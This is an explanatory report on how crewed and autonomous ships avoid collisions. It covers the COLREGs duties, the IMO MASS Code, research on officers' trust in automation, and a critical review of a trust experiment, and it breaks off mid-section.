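# Trust and negotiation between crewed and autonomous ships in collision avoidance

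## How two ships avoid each other, and where a machine enters

No controller directs traffic on the open sea, so ships on converging courses must keep clear of one another themselves. On each ship, the officer of the watch, who is in charge of navigation at the time, judges which nearby ships may come too close, then turns, slows down or deliberately keeps the same course and speed. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which took effect on 15 July 1977, give the officers a common set of rules. Because both know these rules, each can usually predict what the other will do without the two of them talking.

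Some ships now carry systems that can make the same decision. An autonomous ship has systems that can decide on a manoeuvre and carry it out without a person, whether or not there is a crew on board. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. An unmanned ship has nobody on board, and either its own systems or a person ashore steers it. In this report, a crewed ship is a conventional ship that officers navigate from its bridge. When a crewed ship and an autonomous ship meet, the outcome depends partly on trust. Trust is roughly one party's attitude that the other will help it reach its goal, when it is exposed to the consequences if the other does not.

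### The duties under the COLREGs

In the convention's numbering, which NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* reproduces, Rules 4 to 10 apply in any visibility and Rules 11 to 18 only between ships that can see each other. Rule 5 is the duty to keep a look-out, in the words of IMO's *COLREG* (2026) "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", and to appraise the risk of collision from what the look-out reveals. (IMO is the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping.)

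Rule 7 covers how officers judge whether there is a risk of collision. The classic test needs only a compass. If the bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, the two ships are heading for the same place at the same time. Officers must not base a conclusion on scanty radar information, and if in doubt they must assume that the risk exists.

Rule 8 requires the manoeuvre to be positive, made in ample time and large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar. A series of small course changes fails that test because the other ship's officer may not notice them. A turn therefore has to both increase the distance between the ships and show the other ship that the distance is increasing. The ships must pass at a safe distance, for which the rule gives no figure, and the officer must keep checking until the other ship is past and clear.

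Rule 2 qualifies all of these rules. Nobody can use them as an excuse for neglecting the ordinary practice of seamen, and in special circumstances an officer may have to depart from them to avoid immediate danger. Rule 2 is probably the most awkward to program, because it relies on professional judgement and gives no test that a computer could run.

What each ship must do then depends on how the two meet. Under Rule 13, a ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side), and it must keep clear until it is past. Under Rule 14, two ships under engine that meet head-on, on opposite or nearly opposite courses, must both turn to starboard (right) so that they pass port side to port side. When two ships are crossing, Rule 15 requires the one that has the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way and,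 if circumstances admit, avoid crossing ahead of the other.

In crossing and overtaking encounters, then, the roles are unequal. The ship that must keep clear is the give-way ship, and an online reprint of this part of the convention, *Rule 11*, has its duty under Rule 16: to take "early and substantial action to keep well clear". The other is the stand-on ship. (Fishing vessels, sailing vessels and ships that cannot manoeuvre normally have a different order of precedence under Rule 18. In fog, when ships cannot see each other, Rule 19 applies and neither ship stands on.)

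The stand-on ship has the harder job, although it begins by doing nothing. Rule 17 takes it through stages, which the training page *Rule 17* sets out in plain language:

- **Hold on.** At first the stand-on ship must keep its course and speed, so that the give-way ship has something predictable to steer around.
- **May act.** It may manoeuvre on its own as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action. A ship under engine that does so in a crossing should not, if circumstances admit, turn to port for a ship on its own port side.
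- **Must act.** Once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer avoid collision alone, the stand-on ship must take whatever action will best help.

The middle stage deliberately loosened the earlier rule. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained to American mariners that the new rules would let the stand-on ship act somewhat earlier than before. At this stage the stand-on ship may act but does not have to, and the give-way ship's duty continues. Both may therefore properly begin a manoeuvre in the same minute, and neither can be sure whether the other is late or has decided to do nothing. The rule fixes no distance or time at which inaction becomes "apparent", and experienced officers differ about it. A machine needs a number or some other explicit criterion, which the officer on the other ship will not normally know.

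### Measuring an encounter

Two quantities summarise how dangerous an approach is. The closest point of approach is the moment when two ships would be nearest if neither changed course or speed. The DCPA is the distance between them at that moment, and the TCPA is the time left until then.

Both follow from simple vector arithmetic. Let **r** be the position of the other ship relative to one's own, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own, meaning its velocity minus one's own velocity. After a time t the other ship will be at **r** + **v**t. The length of that vector is smallest when

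TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and its length at that time is

DCPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|.

A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their point of closest approach. If the relative velocity is zero, the distance never changes and the formula does not apply.

Suppose an autonomous ship is steering 022°, a little east of north, at 18 knots (nautical miles per hour). A crewed ship is 3.14 nautical miles away on a bearing of 330.6° from it, steering 100°, just south of east, at 12 knots. Both are under engine and in sight of each other. In (east, north) coordinates, the crewed ship lies at **r** = (−1.54, 2.74) nautical miles from the autonomous ship. Its velocity is (11.82, −2.08) knots and the autonomous ship's is (6.74, 16.69), so the relative velocity is **v** = (5.07, −18.77). Then **r** · **v** is about −59.2 and |**v**|² is about 378.2. TCPA is therefore 0.156 hours,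 or 9.4 minutes, and DCPA is 0.77 nautical miles, a little over 1,400 metres.

The autonomous ship is about 51 degrees off the crewed ship's starboard bow and has the crewed ship at the same angle off its own port bow. Under Rule 15 the crewed ship must give way, and the autonomous ship stands on. If both keep their course and speed, the autonomous ship will cross the crewed ship's bow about 0.86 miles ahead, a little over eight minutes from the start. The crewed ship would naturally turn to starboard to pass astern of the other with more room. The table shows how the encounter develops if neither ship manoeuvres, and what a 30-degree turn to starboard by the crewed ship would achieve at each point, treating the turn as instantaneous.

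| Minutes elapsed | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Bearing of the crewed ship from the autonomous ship | DCPA if the crewed ship turns now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.14 | 331° | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.21 | 324° | 1.10 |
| 6 | 1.34 | 310° | 0.94 |
| 9.4 | 0.77 | 255° | too late |

Within nine minutes, the officer on the crewed ship has to notice the other ship, work out the geometry, decide, and leave time for a loaded ship to respond to its helm. Every three minutes spent waiting or talking on the radio reduces the passing distance by about a sixth of a mile. If the autonomous ship were set to stop holding its course and speed at a range of two miles, it would reach that point after 3.7 minutes. The two ships would have hardly more time than that to agree on anything, or to bargain over who turns.

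The example also shows why the rule against turning to port matters. Suppose the crewed ship is still holding its course after three minutes, and the autonomous ship decides to act. A 30-degree turn to starboard would raise the DCPA to about 1.6 miles. The same turn to port would reduce it to almost zero, and the ships would meet about five and a half minutes later. Without the turn, they would have passed three quarters of a mile apart, so an attempt to avoid a collision would have put them on a collision course.

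Officers may disagree even before either ship turns. The bearing changes by only six degrees in the first three minutes and by nearly fifteen in the next three. One officer may judge that a predicted passing distance of 0.77 miles is clear, so that no risk of collision exists and the crossing duties never arise. Another may find that distance too small in open water and expect the give-way ship to manoeuvre. Rule 7 requires an officer in doubt to assume that a risk exists, but it doesn't resolve a disagreement between two officers who are both certain. Between two crewed ships, shared training and custom reduce some of this disagreement. On an autonomous ship, an engineer made part of the judgement months earlier by choosing the thresholds.

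### Who has to trust the machine

The automation on a ship can do anything from offering advice to taking full control, and the clearest way to tell the arrangements apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. With decision support, the system calculates and displays a manoeuvre, but the ship holds its course until the officer acts. Under supervised autonomy, a person watches, and the system carries out the manoeuvre unless they intervene. Unmanned operation means only that nobody is on board. The ship may be deciding for itself under supervision, or a person ashore may be making the decisions and steering it by hand.

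The industry's interest has moved towards the middle of this range. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the ship classification society ABS, describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships to a mixture of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation. This view comes from inside the business of certifying such ships, but it fits the way regulators have drafted their rules. With this mixture, people remain involved in most encounters, though not always on the bridge.

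One of them is the officer on board the ship that the machine steers or advises. This officer can look out of the window, check the system's picture against the view, and take the helm. If the crewed ship in the example had carried a decision-support system, it might have proposed 30 degrees to starboard at once. The officer would then have had to accept, change or ignore the proposed turn, and hesitating would have had the effect shown in the table.

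The remote operator supervises or steers a ship from a remote operations centre ashore. Everything the operator knows about the encounter comes from the ship's own sensors over a data link, so if the sensors miss a small boat, the operator cannot look out of a window and see it. The operator may also be watching other ships, and before taking over must first understand a situation that has been developing for several minutes.

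The officer on the other ship, which in the worked encounter is the crewed one, cannot see what the autonomous ship is calculating, cannot override it and may not know that it is autonomous. The officer still has to rely on it, because turning to starboard to pass astern is a good plan only if the autonomous ship keeps its course and speed, as Rule 17 at first requires. The officer did not choose the machine, was not trained on it and can judge it only by what they see of its movements or hear from it.

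### The MASS Code

The main international text on autonomous ships is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which its Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026 and which took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument. It covers cargo ships, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) specifies as those of 500 gross tonnage or more, and excludes warships. The Code supplements the existing conventions and applies function by function, so a ship with a full crew comes under it if, for example, its collision avoidance is autonomous and the flag state finds the existing rules insufficient for that function. Better automation alone does not turn a conventional ship into a MASS. It is less clear whether the Code covers a system that only advises the crew, since the preamble refers to technology "augmenting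 or replacing" the crew's work.

The code adds little to the COLREGs on collision avoidance and relaxes none of their rules. An autonomous ship has to comply with them and gets no privilege over conventional ships. Its navigation system should be able to follow them. Decisions to change course or speed should be timely and based on an assessment of the risk, and should not create another intolerable risk for anyone else. The code gives no figure for a safe passing distance and no threshold for Rule 17, so the designer and the flag state that approves the ship have to make those choices.

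The provisions on people are more detailed. A human master must be responsible for the ship at all times and have the means to intervene. The master may be in a remote operations centre if nobody is on board, but otherwise should be on the ship. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. The override for the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and able to give control immediately. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take charge.

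It is not yet clear how human oversight will work in an encounter lasting nine minutes. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal commentary on an advanced draft, Friedman (2026) finds a contradiction between defining ships as autonomous and demanding human oversight of them, and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The adopted definition softens the contradiction, because a process counts as autonomous if it can determine its actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A system can decide alone within those conditions while a master keeps the power to step in. The practical difficulty is harder to resolve, because under the code, crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over from an autonomous function without risk to the task. Someone ready to take over in the sixth minute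 of a crossing has probably been following it since the first, so the machine saves them little attention.

The code offers much less to the officer on the other ship. One of its objectives is that all ships should coexist safely, and remote operators should be able to communicate through the ship they control. Software should be transparent and explainable to "relevant personnel", but the provisions on oversight concern the autonomous ship's own crew and operators. The navigation chapter adds nothing to the COLREGs on how an autonomous ship should make its intentions known to a ship it meets.

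Saudi Arabia asked for the code to cover human-automation interaction, which might have taken it further into these matters, but the proposal did not make it into the text. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the committee agreed with its working group that it would be more appropriate to consider the subject in the experience-building phase, a period after adoption when ships are already operating under the code and governments and companies report how it works. For now, the code addresses the subject only through general provisions on human-centred design and on oversight.

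The timetable for binding rules is tight. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) lists the mandatory code as under development in 2028, adopted by 1 July 2030 and in force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations told the working group that this was unrealistic and suggested entry into force in 2036. The group called the date ambitious but kept it, noting that it may need to be reconsidered later. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by another classification society, adds that the mandatory code can be adopted before the experience-building phase is complete. IMO could therefore adopt binding rules on supervision and override before it has much evidence of how people and these systems behave together.

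As of early December 2026, the phase has no framework. The working group ran out of time to discuss one in May, and the committee deferred the work to its next session, described in IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). The draft instructions for that session include deciding what data ships should report, and the Saudi paper is on the list of documents to consider.

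## What it means to trust a machine with a manoeuvre

In the worked encounter, turning to starboard and passing astern was a good plan only if the officer on the crewed ship could count on the autonomous ship to hold its course. Automation researchers call the state of mind behind such a decision trust, and they distinguish it from the decision itself. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to depend on machines, gives a standard definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual stands to lose by it. As Wisniewski et al. point out, trust is irrelevant when an agent is certain to help. An officer also doesn't need to trust two distant ships to avoid each other, because nothing happens to the officer if they fail.

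Lee and See place this attitude in a chain that runs from belief to action. An officer's belief that a system has handled similar crossings well supports a favourable attitude, which inclines the officer to accept the turn that the system proposes. Whether the officer then accepts it also depends on other things, such as having the time. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) puts trust one step later in the chain, defining it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. An officer may expect the system to keep the ship clear and still be unwilling to let it turn the ship unchecked, and so trust it under Lee and See's definition but not under the 1995 one.

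### Where trust comes from

Trust belongs to the person who is judging, whereas trustworthiness is a property of whatever is being judged. Mayer and colleagues divide the trustworthiness of people into ability, which is skill within a particular domain; benevolence, which is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit; and integrity, which is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. Lee and See recast the list for machines as performance, process and purpose. For a collision avoidance system, performance would be its record of safe passes, process would be whether its algorithm suits the encounter, and purpose would be whether its owner is using it for what its designers intended. A system built for the open ocean fails the test of purpose when switched on in a harbour, even if its record is perfect. In Lee and See's account, trust that rests on only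 one of these bases is fragile because a single surprise can remove it.

How much a person trusts automation also depends on the person and the circumstances. Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review of 127 studies, also called *Trust in automation*, sorts these differences in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. According to *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024), which sets out the model, situational trust depends on the task's difficulty, workload and risk, and on the person's mood, expertise and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust concerns the particular system. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programming tools, describes an initial part, formed beforehand from reputation and experience of similar systems, and a dynamic part that changes with use.

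People who may have to trust an autonomous ship draw on these layers to very different degrees. An officer on board can build up learned trust over hundreds of crossings. Aalberg, Holen and colleagues (2024), in *Does it do the same as we would?*, watched and interviewed officers on highly automated Norwegian car ferries and found that hands-on experience had turned their scepticism into trust, and sometimes into overreliance. An officer on another ship may meet a given machine only once, for nine minutes, and have little to go on except disposition and hearsay. A remote operator has long experience of the system, but if its sensors regularly miss a certain kind of small boat without anything going wrong, the operator may never find out, and the misses will not lower their trust.

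Professional pride seems to matter as well. *Pride and mistrust?* (Aalberg, 2024), based on a survey of 2,016 bridge officers on Norwegian ships, found that officers who were more committed to their profession trusted autonomy less. The link was strongest among younger officers. However, the statistical model explained little of the variation in trust, so most of the variation has other causes.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

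Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what a machine does or says, with or without trusting it. Compliance is doing what an order, a rule or an alarm calls for. Behaviour depends on self-confidence as well as trust. Of two officers who trust a system equally, the one who doubts their own shiphandling is more likely to leave the manoeuvre to it. An officer who trusts neither the system nor their own skill has no comfortable choice. Lee and See cite a driving study in which drivers' workload increased when they had both low trust in automated hazard signs and low self-confidence.

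The Norwegian ferries show that officers can rely on a machine without complying with its alarms. Their auto-crossing system steers along a fixed route and sounds an alarm near the dock, when the safety procedure requires the navigator to take over. If nobody does, the system makes an emergency stop and holds the ferry in place. Aalberg, in *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, describes officers who deliberately ignored the alarm in fog, let the ferry stop, and used the pause to study their surroundings before docking. They relied on the machine more than the procedure allowed, so counting obeyed alarms would have been a misleading measure of their trust.

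Similar confusions can arise in a collision encounter. Suppose the two ships in the worked example swap controllers, so that a human officer commands the stand-on ship and a machine controls the ship that must give way. The officer holds course and speed, and for several minutes relies on the machine to make a turn that their safety depends on. We cannot tell from this whether the officer trusts the machine, because Rule 17 requires them to hold course and speed anyway. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when an outside control will punish the other party for cheating. In most of their examples the person who cooperates has little to lose, whereas the stand-on officer has a great deal to lose and has not chosen to risk it.

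Trust starts to affect what this officer does once the rule permits action. An officer who trusts the approaching machine may wait a little longer before concluding that it will not turn, while one who doesn't may manoeuvre as soon as the rule allows. Even then, an early manoeuvre is weak evidence of distrust, since a cautious officer might do the same with a ship they trusted.

A tired officer at four in the morning may accept every manoeuvre that a decision-support system proposes without reading it. This officer also relies on the system, but without exercising judgement and not necessarily with any trust. People with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it, according to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022). Mayer and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in which trust means choosing one option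 over others while knowing that it may disappoint, and confidence means considering no alternatives. By that definition, the tired officer hardly trusts the system. The ship's log would contain the same acceptances if a colleague had checked every proposal. The difference would appear only if the system proposed something dangerous, such as a turn to port across the other ship's bow, which the tired officer would also accept.

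A third officer who trusts the machine's radar tracking but not how it applies the rules will use its DCPA and TCPA figures but work out their own manoeuvre. A single trust score would be misleading for this officer. Mayer and colleagues call trust domain specific, and Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that follows the capabilities of separate functions. A ferry officer quoted by Aalberg trusted an automatic system in this way. The officer said it left the people on the bridge free to concentrate on the look-out, because they knew where the ferry would go unless they had to give way to another boat. That view was accurate, since the system keeps to a route but cannot avoid collisions.

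Aalberg's survey figures show a similar split among more people. On a scale from 1 to 5, bridge officers gave the automation already on board an average of 4.08 for trust, while seafarers in general gave increased autonomy 2.19. The comparison is rough because the groups and questions differed. The officers rated whether they could rely on systems they used, and the seafarers rated whether more automation and self-driving ships would make seafaring safer. But the comparison does rule out a general suspicion of all machines.

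### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it.

An invented example shows why the words "in the situation at hand" are needed. A decision-support system proposes a sound manoeuvre in 99% of open-sea crossings and 85% of crowded ones. It handles 1,000 crossings, 800 of them in open sea, so 96.2% of its proposals are sound overall. An officer who knows only that overall figure trusts the system equally in both settings. Suppose the officer has time to check 250 proposals and that a check always reveals a bad one.

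| | Open sea | Crowded water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Unsound proposals | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Caught on average, checking 250 at random | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Caught on average, checking all 200 crowded crossings and 50 others | 0.5 | 30 | 30.5 |

The officer's trust is right on average, but it is too low in open sea and too high in crowded water. The error in open sea is slight and does little harm. In crowded water it is eleven percentage points, and four fifths of the bad proposals come from there. An officer who noticed the difference could catch three times as many bad proposals with the same effort. In Lee and See's terms, this officer's trust lacks resolution, because large changes in capability produce little or no change in trust. Real systems probably vary in this way. A review by Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), *Safety and efficiency of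 human-MASS interactions*, suggests that the open sea may need very little human intervention while a port approach needs a good deal.

Experience corrects the error only slowly. If failures are independent, the chance that ten crowded crossings in a row go well is 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 20%. About one officer in five would see a perfect record in the first ten and might reasonably conclude that crowded water is no problem.

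Calibration alone does not tell the officer when to check a proposal, either. If p is the chance that the proposal is sound, L the loss from following an unsound one and c the burden of checking, then a check is worthwhile when (1 − p)L is greater than c. L must therefore be more than 100 times c when p is 99%, but only about seven times c when p is 85%. Many bad proposals would lead only to an awkward pass, but some could lead to a collision, which is far worse than losing a minute of attention. Even a perfectly calibrated officer may thus have good reason to check the 99% system, provided that the check does not take time needed to turn or to watch a third ship.

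The most obvious danger of overtrust is that nobody stops a bad proposal, but officers may also gradually lose their skills. *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) describes an analysis of written comments from 1,009 captains and mates, one of whom complained that crews were getting lazy because they expected an alarm for everything. Aalberg, who carried out the analysis with Trond Kongsvik, was surprised by how many worried about losing their own skills. If they are right, overtrust reinforces itself, because an officer who has stopped practising is less able to recognise a bad manoeuvre or take over from the machine.

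Undertrust wastes time and can be dangerous. In the original worked encounter, an officer who spent three minutes reworking a sound proposal would lose about a sixth of a mile of passing distance. Song (2025) warns in *Human-MASS Interaction in Decision-Making for Safety and Efficiency in Mixed Waterborne Transport* that a lack of trust may also lead operators to intervene unnecessarily. Suppose the crewed ship turns after three minutes, and at that moment a nervous remote operator overrides the autonomous ship, which was correctly holding its course, and turns it 30 degrees to port. The ships would then pass 0.42 miles apart instead of 1.10.

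Some apparent undertrust may have little to do with reliability. In his doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), Aalberg argues that officers' mistrust of autonomous ships can come from an unspoken worry that seamanship and professional independence will be valued less. Better performance figures would not reassure officers who have this worry.

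### Whether the rules leave room for trust

One could argue that calibration is irrelevant because an officer on watch should not trust a machine at all. The argument rests on Rule 5, which requires a look-out, Rule 7, which prohibits assumptions based on scanty information, and Rule 2, which lets nobody neglect ordinary seamanlike care. Lee and See describe trust as taking the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical. An officer who relies on trust instead of keeping a look-out has broken Rule 5, and one who reasons that an approaching ship will turn because ships of its type usually do has made the kind of assumption Rule 7 prohibits.

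Walker et al. (2023) observe that a system that never failed should always be trusted, but that complex automation cannot be perfectly reliable. Unconditional trust is therefore never justified, and the rules sensibly leave no room for it.

But the same rules also make ships depend on each other. Rule 17 obliges the stand-on ship to keep its course and speed at first, when a look-out can tell its officer where the other ship is and how it is moving, but not whether it will turn. The give-way ship in turn relies on the stand-on ship to keep its course and speed. Depending on another ship's future behaviour cannot in itself be bad seamanship, because Rule 17 requires it.

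A defender of the argument can answer that this is compliance, as with the stand-on officer above, and that an officer can obey the rule without trusting anyone. That is true of the first stage but harder to maintain about the next, when the officer may act if the give-way ship does not. To judge whether that ship is late, the officer needs some idea of when it would normally have turned. Officers have formed that expectation about other officers over whole careers, but with an autonomous ship they have to get it from somewhere else.

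The argument also treats trust and checking as alternatives, but on either definition they can go together. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which an officer can hold while taking compass bearings, and for Mayer and colleagues it does not depend on whether one can monitor the other party. There is also some evidence against the assumption that trust stops people checking. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for those who scored low. One laboratory result is weak evidence, and this one surprised the reviewers.

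The rules, then, forbid relying on the machine without keeping a look-out. This most affects the officer on board, who can usually check the machine's picture of the traffic and breaks Rule 5 by not doing so. The officer on the other ship cannot inspect the machine. The rules allow that officer to trust it provisionally, only while the bearings and range still leave time to act and the machine's ship is doing what it should.

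### Benevolence and integrity in a machine

Mayer and colleagues wrote about people and restricted their definition to a party that is "perceived to act and react with volition". A collision avoidance system has no goodwill towards anyone and is not tempted to break its word, so it would be simpler to drop benevolence and integrity and ask only whether the machine is competent and predictable. The review by Song and colleagues comes close to this, defining human trust in autonomous ships as a belief in the system's ability to maintain situational awareness and carry out its tasks.

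Predictability alone is not enough for trust, however. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. The boss is predictable, and for that reason nobody will risk bringing bad news. Similarly, if an autonomous ship always crossed a third of a mile ahead of others to save fuel, officers would soon learn to expect this and keep away.

In this example, the other officers would object to how the ship's software weighs their safety against the ship's fuel bill. Their objection is about benevolence, even though the weighting is numerical. Lee and See say that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) interprets benevolence in a machine as agreement between its goals and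 the user's. That works for the officer on board and the remote operator, but the officer on the other ship is not a user, and nobody tuned the system to suit them. They have to trust that the people who built and approved it gave proper weight to the safety of other ships.

Integrity looks easier to translate, because the COLREGs are a public set of principles and a machine can be made to follow them strictly, but officers also expect good seamanship. The ferry officers whom Aalberg and colleagues studied came to trust the automation when it sailed as they would have, and good seamanship sometimes departs from the rules. Ferry captains told Aalberg that on some Norwegian routes, the crews of large cruise ships more or less expect a ferry to wait for them even when the ferry is the stand-on ship, because it can turn much more easily. Some captains thought following the rules blindly there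 could put them in real danger.

An autonomous ferry on such a route would hold its course, as Rule 17 requires. An officer who knew only the rules would expect this, but the captain of the cruise ship would be counting on the ferry to wait.

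## How officers' trust rises and falls during an encounter

Officers form their expectations of a machine over months or years, but their trust can also change during the few minutes of a single crossing. The most detailed study of those changes is a 2025 experiment by Song and colleagues, who asked 26 captains, officers and pilots how much they trusted an autonomous ship at five stages of an encounter, from before anything had happened until the ships were clear of each other.

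### Watching a ship give way

Song and colleagues told the participants that they were watching an autonomous ship, a 225-metre bulk carrier heading east at 10.5 knots. A 190-metre container ship approached from its starboard side, heading north at 12 knots, so the bulk carrier had to give way. A hidden ship operator actually steered the bulk carrier according to a script. This method, called a Wizard of Oz design, lets researchers decide exactly what the supposed machine does.

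The bulk carrier avoided the container ship in four ways. In the first phase, it turned to starboard in one run and to port in the other, both times at the point where officers would normally expect a manoeuvre. Rule 15 does not name a side, but a starboard turn takes the ship behind the other one, while a port turn tends to leave it ahead. Song and colleagues classed the port turn as neglecting the COLREGs. In the second phase, after a break, the ship turned to starboard both times, once early and once at the last feasible moment. The container ship always held its course and speed, and no run ended in a collision. Some participants saw each pair of runs in the opposite order, which made no detectable difference.

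After each run the participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 for five stages: the start, routine navigation, the decision on how to avoid the other ship, the manoeuvre itself, and the end.

Officers' average trust stayed just below the scale's midpoint of 4 throughout the encounter, ranging from 3.62 to 3.94 across the stages. It rose slightly during routine navigation, fell when the ship began to decide, was still low during the manoeuvre and partly recovered afterwards. The differences between stages were statistically significant (p = 0.024, which means that if stage made no difference, chance alone would produce variation at least this large about 2.4% of the time). Trust also differed significantly depending on which of the four runs the officers had watched (p = 0.002). When the ship turned at the standard time, officers trusted the starboard turn more than the port turn (p below 0.001).

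The highest and lowest stage averages are only 0.32 points apart, though Song and colleagues call the fall sharp. Individual ratings at a given stage typically varied by about 1.5 points either side of the average. In their statistical model, the stage, the manoeuvre and the participants' backgrounds together explained 34% of the variation in the ratings. Adding each participant's general tendency to give high or low ratings raised this to 77%, so that tendency explained more of the variation than all the other factors combined.

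### What caused the dip

Song and colleagues found no sign that the dip in trust depended on whether the ship turned to port or to starboard (interaction between stage and condition, p = 0.725). If the dip reflected the officers' judgement of the manoeuvre, trust should have fallen further when the ship turned to port. The sight of a container ship closing at nearly 16 knots may be enough to explain the dip. However, a test on 26 people could easily miss a moderate interaction, so the manoeuvre may have contributed.

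The dip is even harder to interpret because participants rated their trust at all five stages, including their "initial" trust, after the run was over. The port and starboard runs at standard timing were meant to be identical up to the decision. If the starboard turn had the same advantage at every stage, as the missing interaction between turn direction and stage suggests, participants said they had trusted the starboard-turning ship more even before it did anything different, which could only be hindsight. An officer who has just watched a ship turn the wrong way may well remember having had doubts from the beginning.

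Research outside shipping gives some reason to expect that memory and outcome affect such ratings. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid. Failures changed their trust more than successes did, and they showed outcome bias, meaning they tended to judge a decision by how it turned out. Every run in the ship experiment turned out well, so outcome bias should have raised the scores for all four manoeuvres. The officers still gave the port turn lower scores. Their preference for the orthodox turn is therefore the experiment's most robust result, although it reflects their judgement of the whole run rather than of any particular minute.

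The evidence on timing is much weaker. Song and colleagues conclude that turning too early or too late reduces trust, but they give a p-value for only one comparison between individual manoeuvres, port against starboard. For early and last-moment turns, they rely on averages in a graph. All the standard-time runs also came in the first phase and all the early and late ones in the second, when every participant had already watched two encounters, one of them with a port turn. That experience could partly explain any difference between standard and early turns.

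Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to take early and substantial action. If officers really did distrust an early turn, a designer would have to choose between complying with the rule by a wide margin and keeping the supervisor's confidence. Song and colleagues advise against manoeuvres that are "too proactive", but their data only weakly support making a ship wait.

The paper is also inconsistent about its sample size and setting. Its table of experimental groups lists 20 people for each order of viewing, or 40 in all, but 26 took part. According to the methods section, participants were at a full ship simulator with radar and an electronic chart, but according to the discussion, they watched simulator videos in an online questionnaire. Someone watching a video at a desk probably feels less threatened by an approaching ship than someone standing on a simulated bridge.

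The label "autonomous" may itself have affected the scores. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, describes research in which people worked with a hidden human whom they believed to be an AI. That belief alone lowered their ratings of how well the team thought together. Song and colleagues had no run in which they told participants that an officer was steering, so the dip might reflect how any officer feels when someone else has the helm and another ship is getting close.

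### Experience, age and type of ship

In the experiment by Song and colleagues, none of the participants' background characteristics significantly affected their overall level of trust. However, the way trust changed from stage to stage varied with age (p < 0.001), experience (p = 0.034) and the type of ship participants knew best (p = 0.037). Rank made no detectable difference. The groups behind these results were very small.

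| Participants | Number | Trust over the five stages |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years' experience | 5 | High and fairly stable |
| 5 to 8 years | 8 | Highest at the start, clearly lower by the avoidance stages |
| Over 8 years | 13 | Lower at the start, then drifting slightly down |
| Familiar with tankers | 6 | Higher than the others throughout |
| Familiar with special-purpose ships | 3 | Marked fall from routine navigation to the manoeuvre |

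With three people in a group, one sceptic can markedly lower the group's average trust. The age result has the smallest p-value but is the hardest to interpret. Participants over 40 had relatively high and stable trust, while those under 30 lost more trust as the encounter developed. But participants' ages ran from 29 to 55, so everyone in the younger group must have been 29. Older officers have usually been at sea for longer, yet the oldest officers were among the more trusting and the most experienced were among the less trusting. The sample is too small to separate the effects of age and experience.

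*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026), however, reports a larger survey in which neither age nor sea experience had a significant effect on trust. Professional seafarers and nautical students saw still images of two encounters, together with advice from a simulated AI assistant. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it, and about half of these were captains or officers of the watch. The result closest to significance was a difference between age groups in the more crowded encounter (p = 0.062).

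Average trust in the assistant was also nearly the same in the two encounters (p = 0.936), although one was a clear case and the other involved four additional ships, a fishing boat and a buoy. The assistant's advice was always sound, and crowded traffic alone does not seem to lower trust in such a system. But people rated their trust only once per encounter, so the ratings would not show a temporary dip. The assistant also only gave advice and left the decision to them, whereas in the simulator experiment the supposed machine made the turn itself and the observer could only watch.

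### Competence, safety and a model of trust

After each run, participants said how far they could count on the ship to avoid collisions, how predictable it was by normal maritime practice, how closely it behaved like a well-trained human operator, whether it would cope with all collision situations, and how unsafe they had felt. Song and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, to find out what these ratings consisted of. The first four questions formed one factor, which they named System Competence. The question about feeling unsafe formed the other factor, Situational Safety, by itself.

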